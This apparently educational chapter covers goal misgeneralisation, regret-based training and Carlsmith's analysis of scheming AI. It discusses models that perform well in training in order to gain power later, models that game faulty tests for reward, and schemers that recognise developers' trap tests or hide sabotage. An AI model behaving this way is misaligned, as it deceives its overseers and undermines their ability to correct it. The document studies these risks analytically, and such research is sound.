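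Training rarely finds the very best policy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the *optimisation error*, the shortfall at which training may stop, and let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training. With rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem states that if

$$\alpha \le \varepsilon,$$

there is a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly and still comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward in training. The proof is short. Such a policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so it loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If a share $\beta$ of the levels it meets after training are distinguishing, it then falls short by more than $\beta C$. With $\beta = 100\%$ and $C = 0.4$, a policy that looked nearly perfect in training would lose more than 0.4 of a possible 1.

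| Distinguishing levels in training | Largest possible loss in training | Can pass if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 | Can pass if $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2% | 0.02 | Not guaranteed | Yes |

The proxy policy may still succeed where the theorem doesn't guarantee it, because the theorem allows for the worst case, in which the policy loses the full reward on every distinguishing level. An agent that ignores the coin in CoinRun loses only about 0.41 on each of these levels, so if they made up 2% of all levels, it would still be within 0.01 of the best policy.

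The theorem shows only that a bad policy is possible. A policy that pursues the true goal also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, and the theorem does not account for the inductive biases that determine which one an agent learns. In CoinRun, for example, the proxy policy lost at most 0.8% of the reward, and the agents probably fell short of perfect play by more than that, yet most of the failures disappeared.

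#### The same share in different games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the threshold in three simple grid games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. They generated new levels throughout training and tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. In *ordinary training*, the levels come from a fixed mixture.

| Game | Proxy goal | Share needed in ordinary training |
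|---|---|---|
| Cheese, usually in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese, usually on a dish | Go to the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The first two games are both mazes with a single piece of cheese, but their thresholds differ tenfold, possibly because the cheese and the dish are both objects that the agent has to find, whereas the corner is always in the same place. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, the corner would be more available. Training for much longer made agents only slightly more reliable in the dish game.

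Langosco and colleagues did not try shares below 2% in CoinRun, so the threshold there could be lower. In two of the three grid games, a share of 2% was not enough.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

The agent generates its own experience by playing levels, so a designer can change the reward gap by choosing which levels it plays. The method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied looks for levels with high *regret*, the best possible reward in a level minus the reward the agent gets. For a mouse that heads for the corner, regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when it isn't. Replaying high-regret levels therefore makes distinguishing levels more common. If their share rises from 1% to 50%, the most reward that a proxy policy can lose on average rises from 0.01 to 0.5.

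In the ideal version, an adversary picks the mixture of levels with the highest regret, and training finds a policy that keeps even this regret low. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of zero has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture, including one of only distinguishing levels. Unlike the theorem about ordinary training, this guarantee holds for every policy that meets the condition, whatever the inductive bias.

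Real methods only approximate the adversary. One stores and replays levels on which the agent seems to have high regret. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also creates new levels by making small random changes to the stored ones. In the corner game, every version tested produced agents that went to the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, a tenth of the share that ordinary training needed, and some versions worked with less.

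The results depended heavily on how well the method could estimate regret. The researchers could calculate the best possible reward exactly by solving each level with a separate algorithm. Using these exact values, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every share they tested above zero, including 0.001%. Most real tasks have no such algorithm, so the best possible reward is usually estimated as the highest reward the agent has achieved on that level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. Distinguishing levels there have few chests, so the agent rarely does well on them by chance, and the estimate understates its regret.

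Replay also cannot amplify distinguishing levels that never occur. When the original mixture contained none, ACCEL prevented the failure only if its random changes could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

Reweighting, the nearest equivalent for classifiers, often fails because a network memorises the few counterexamples it has. These games could generate as many distinguishing levels as the method needed, which probably explains part of the better result. The guarantee also holds only if the reward is right in those unusual levels. If people assign the reward and misjudge the unusual cases, as in the example of the stolen diamond, training on more of them would strengthen the wrong goal.

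### How much reward a motive costs

In a maze, a researcher can move the cheese to see what the agent was pursuing. More capable systems might have different motives that lead to exactly the same behaviour throughout training. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* examines models it calls *schemers*, which perform well in training because this helps them gain power later, to pursue some goal beyond the training task. Other models might earn the same reward because they want the reward itself or because they want what the designers are rewarding.

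Arguments about which of these kinds of model training will produce are often based on simplicity and speed. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, but it has to do extra reasoning to get from that goal to good behaviour. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways these properties could matter. They could be *contributors to reward*, which would create a reward gap. For example, a simpler goal takes up fewer weights, and the model can use the spare ones to perform better. Or they could be *extra criteria* that training favours independently of the reward, which would be an inductive bias.

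Carlsmith compares the problem to predicting which house someone will buy when they search very hard for the cheapest one but also have other, poorly understood preferences. The best guess is to go by the price. Going by reward is likewise reasonable if training optimises it hard enough. For small gaps, the experiments on classifiers are evidence against this, since networks relied more on an easy feature even when doing so increased their loss by 0.175 nats.

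#### A tenth of a percent of the computation

Carlsmith also roughly estimates the sizes involved. If a model can carry out 10,000 sequential steps of computation for each input, and a schemer spends ten of them working out that it should do well in training, this extra reasoning uses 0.1% of the computation. Storing a more complicated goal, such as honesty, might take a million weights out of a trillion, or 0.0001%. The extra reasoning takes up a share a thousand times larger, and Carlsmith's best guess is that this disadvantage outweighs the benefit of the schemer's simpler goal.

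The two percentages measure different things, however, and there is no known way to convert steps into weights. The model would also need fewer extra steps if it could do the reasoning in parallel with its other work or remember the conclusion instead of deriving it again for every input. It would need more if it also had to keep checking whether it was safe to act on its real goal, especially if its developers were setting traps. Active sabotage during training would require still more steps, because the model would have to hide it.

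A schemer might also be worse at the task. Carlsmith imagines two people who stack bricks for a million years, one because they love it and the other to earn money for something else. The first may well develop better habits and a better eye for the work. Carlsmith considers this argument speculative and gives it little weight.

Even a real 0.1% difference in computation might be too small to influence training. Suppose that a model's success rate rises with the logarithm of its computation, gaining 5 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Then 0.1% more computation raises the success rate by about 0.002 points. At a success rate near 50%, two models that differ by this much would each need over four billion attempts before the difference reached two standard errors. Carlsmith expects that much larger influences, such as how much room a model gets to write out its reasoning or when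 training stops, could obscure differences of this kind.

The small gap in reward could still matter if it pushed the weights in a consistent direction for long enough. But if the gap appeared only on the hardest problems, most updates would lack that push.

#### Counting goals

Many more goals lead to scheming than to any particular honest motive, so some people conclude that training will probably produce a schemer. This argument resembles the volume argument about weight settings. Carlsmith gives some credence to a loose version of it but doubts the strict version, which assumes that training is equally likely to pick any model with a high reward. If schemers as a class earn slightly less reward, their greater number may matter little. Even if there were $2^{100}$ schemers for every other model, 100 steps of gradient descent that each halved the set of remaining models would cancel that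 advantage.

In the Bayesian calculation from earlier, odds of $2^{100}$ to one amount to 69 nats, and a gap of 0.01 nats per example would cancel them after about 6,900 examples. Both calculations apply only if training favours the other model at least slightly. If a schemer behaves identically in every training episode, training provides no evidence against it, and the inductive bias alone decides which model is learned.

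### Selection by reward, plus a prior

*Behavioural selection* combines these considerations by treating each motive as a pattern of computation that influences some of the model's actions. If the actions earn a high reward, training strengthens the pattern that caused them, so patterns survive when their behaviour leads to their own survival. One can predict how well a motive will do by tracing the effects of its actions. Good actions lead to reward, reward leads to influence over the model's behaviour after training, and that influence can lead to long-term power.

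Several kinds of motive fit this chain equally well. A *reward-seeker*'s goal is the reward or something very close to it. A schemer's goal is something further along the chain, such as power, that it needs the reward to reach. A third kind of model has no overall goal, only habits that each earn reward in the situations where they apply. All three can earn the maximum reward, so the reward gap between them is zero.

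When the reward contains mistakes, a model with the motive the developers intended may earn less reward than a model with a different motive. Suppose 2% of the programming tasks in training contain a faulty test, which a model can pass only by writing code specifically for that test. A model whose motive is to write correct code fails these tasks and earns, on average, up to 0.02 less reward per task than one whose motive is to pass the tests.

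The outcome depends on the model's initial motives as well as on selection, and some of those motives start much stronger than others. This *prior* includes habits learned from human text during pretraining, as well as any preference of the training process for simple goals or short reasoning. The result should resemble a compromise between prior and reward, so the motive with the highest reward need not win. Current models probably finish training without learning some kinds of cheating that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. This is the problem of small $q$ again. If a model tries a trick once in a million attempts, the average push toward it is about a millionth of its extra reward.

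A model's motives matter because they can affect its later behaviour. A model that cheats on tests out of habit may do nothing unusual in a situation without tests, but one that cheats because it wants reward may find new ways to get it. Developers can try to tell motives apart by credibly offering a model reward for a harmful act. A pure reward-seeker would accept, while a schemer that wants to remain in use might refuse. However, selecting models based on their responses favours schemers that recognise the test.

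One objection to this picture is that counting possible goals is not very informative without knowing how a network's prior is spread over them. Whether speed belongs in the prior is also disputed, since slow reasoning might count against a motive only by reducing the reward. Speed does partly belong in the prior, because a network's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can do in sequence, whatever the reward.

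The order of events during training may matter in ways that a prior and a total reward don't capture. If training penalizes a clumsy form of cheating early on, the model may stop exploring similar behavior and never find a subtle version that would have earned more reward. Developers also shape a model's motives directly, for example by training it on written descriptions of how it should behave, and they change the training when they dislike the result.

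The most serious omission from the behavioural selection account may be the model's own thinking. A system that reflects on its goals, or keeps memories that other copies of it can read, could develop motives that no reward selected. Similarly, culture as well as natural selection has done a great deal to shape human motives. Behavioural selection is therefore a more plausible account of the next few generations of models than of systems that largely direct their own development.

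### How many environments a rare motive needs

A toy model of reinforcement learning shows how a rare motive could take over when training covers many different environments. The model sorts each attempt at a task into one of two kinds. In a *reward-seeking* attempt, the agent reasons about how its work will be scored and acts on that. In every other attempt, it relies on a *local skill*, which it has learned for that environment. If a share $p$ of attempts are reward-seeking, the average reward is

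$$R = p\,s_R + (1-p)\,s_L,$$

where $s_R$ and $s_L$ are the average rewards for the two kinds of attempt. Training raises all three quantities when doing so increases the reward. Each depends on a single underlying number through an S-shaped curve, so it changes slowly near 0 and 1.

The outcome depends on three properties. The *skill gap* is $s_R - s_L$, and reward-seeking becomes more common only while it is positive. *Learnability* is how fast each skill improves with practice. *Transfer* is how much an improvement in one environment carries over to the others.

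In a single environment, a rare motive such as reward-seeking usually loses to the local skill, even if it starts with an advantage. Reward-seeking spreads slowly at first because few attempts involve it and can reinforce it, while the model mostly practices the local skill. The local skill may therefore catch up before reward-seeking becomes common. Reward-seeking can still win if its initial advantage is large enough or if it improves much faster with practice.

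If reward-seeking transfers between environments and local skills don't, adding environments has the same effect as making reward-seeking easier to learn. Every environment reinforces a model's habit of considering how its work will be scored, but knowing the quirks of one game helps only in that game.

A simplified version makes it possible to calculate the number of environments needed. Suppose that reward-seeking transfers completely, local skills not at all, and both respond equally fast to the reward. Suppose also that reward-seeking attempts succeed half the time throughout. Let $p_0$ be the initial share of such attempts and $n$ the number of environments. While $p$ is small,

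$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx n\,p^2\,(s_R - s_L),$$

where one factor of $p$ comes from how rarely the agent tries reward-seeking and the other from the S-shaped curve. The table gives the number of environments at which half of all attempts are reward-seeking by the time the local skill has caught up.

| Initial share of reward-seeking | Local skill starts at 20% (gap 0.3) | Local skill starts at 40% (gap 0.1) |
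|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 120 |
| 1% | 90 | 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 890 | 12,000 |

A motive ten times rarer requires about ten times as many environments. The skill gap has a larger effect. Halving a small gap roughly quadruples the number of environments required, because a smaller gap both exerts less pressure on training and closes sooner. If local skills are twice as easy to learn, the number doubles.

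These figures depend on the simplifications, but the same trend appeared in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed in their skills, learnability and similarity to one another. The rarer a motive was, the more variety it needed to take over. These simulations still assumed that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills.

Either assumption could be wrong. Knowing how a program will be scored is of little use to an agent that can't write programs, so reward-seeking may depend on the local skill and have no advantage of its own. But if a reward-seeking agent can use every local skill as it improves, its advantage might never disappear, and it would take over more easily than in the table. Reward-seeking also isn't the only ability that helps in many environments. Arithmetic and careful reasoning do too, and careful reasoning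 could improve the alternative just as much.

The model also has only two categories, but real reasoning can be partly about the score and partly about the task. Improvements from different environments may not simply add together, either. Nobody has yet tested the equations on language models. Large existing training runs would make a poor first test because too many things change at once to isolate any one assumption. It would be better to start with small models, where researchers can set the skill gap, learnability and transfer, then count how many environments it takes for reward-seeking to spread.
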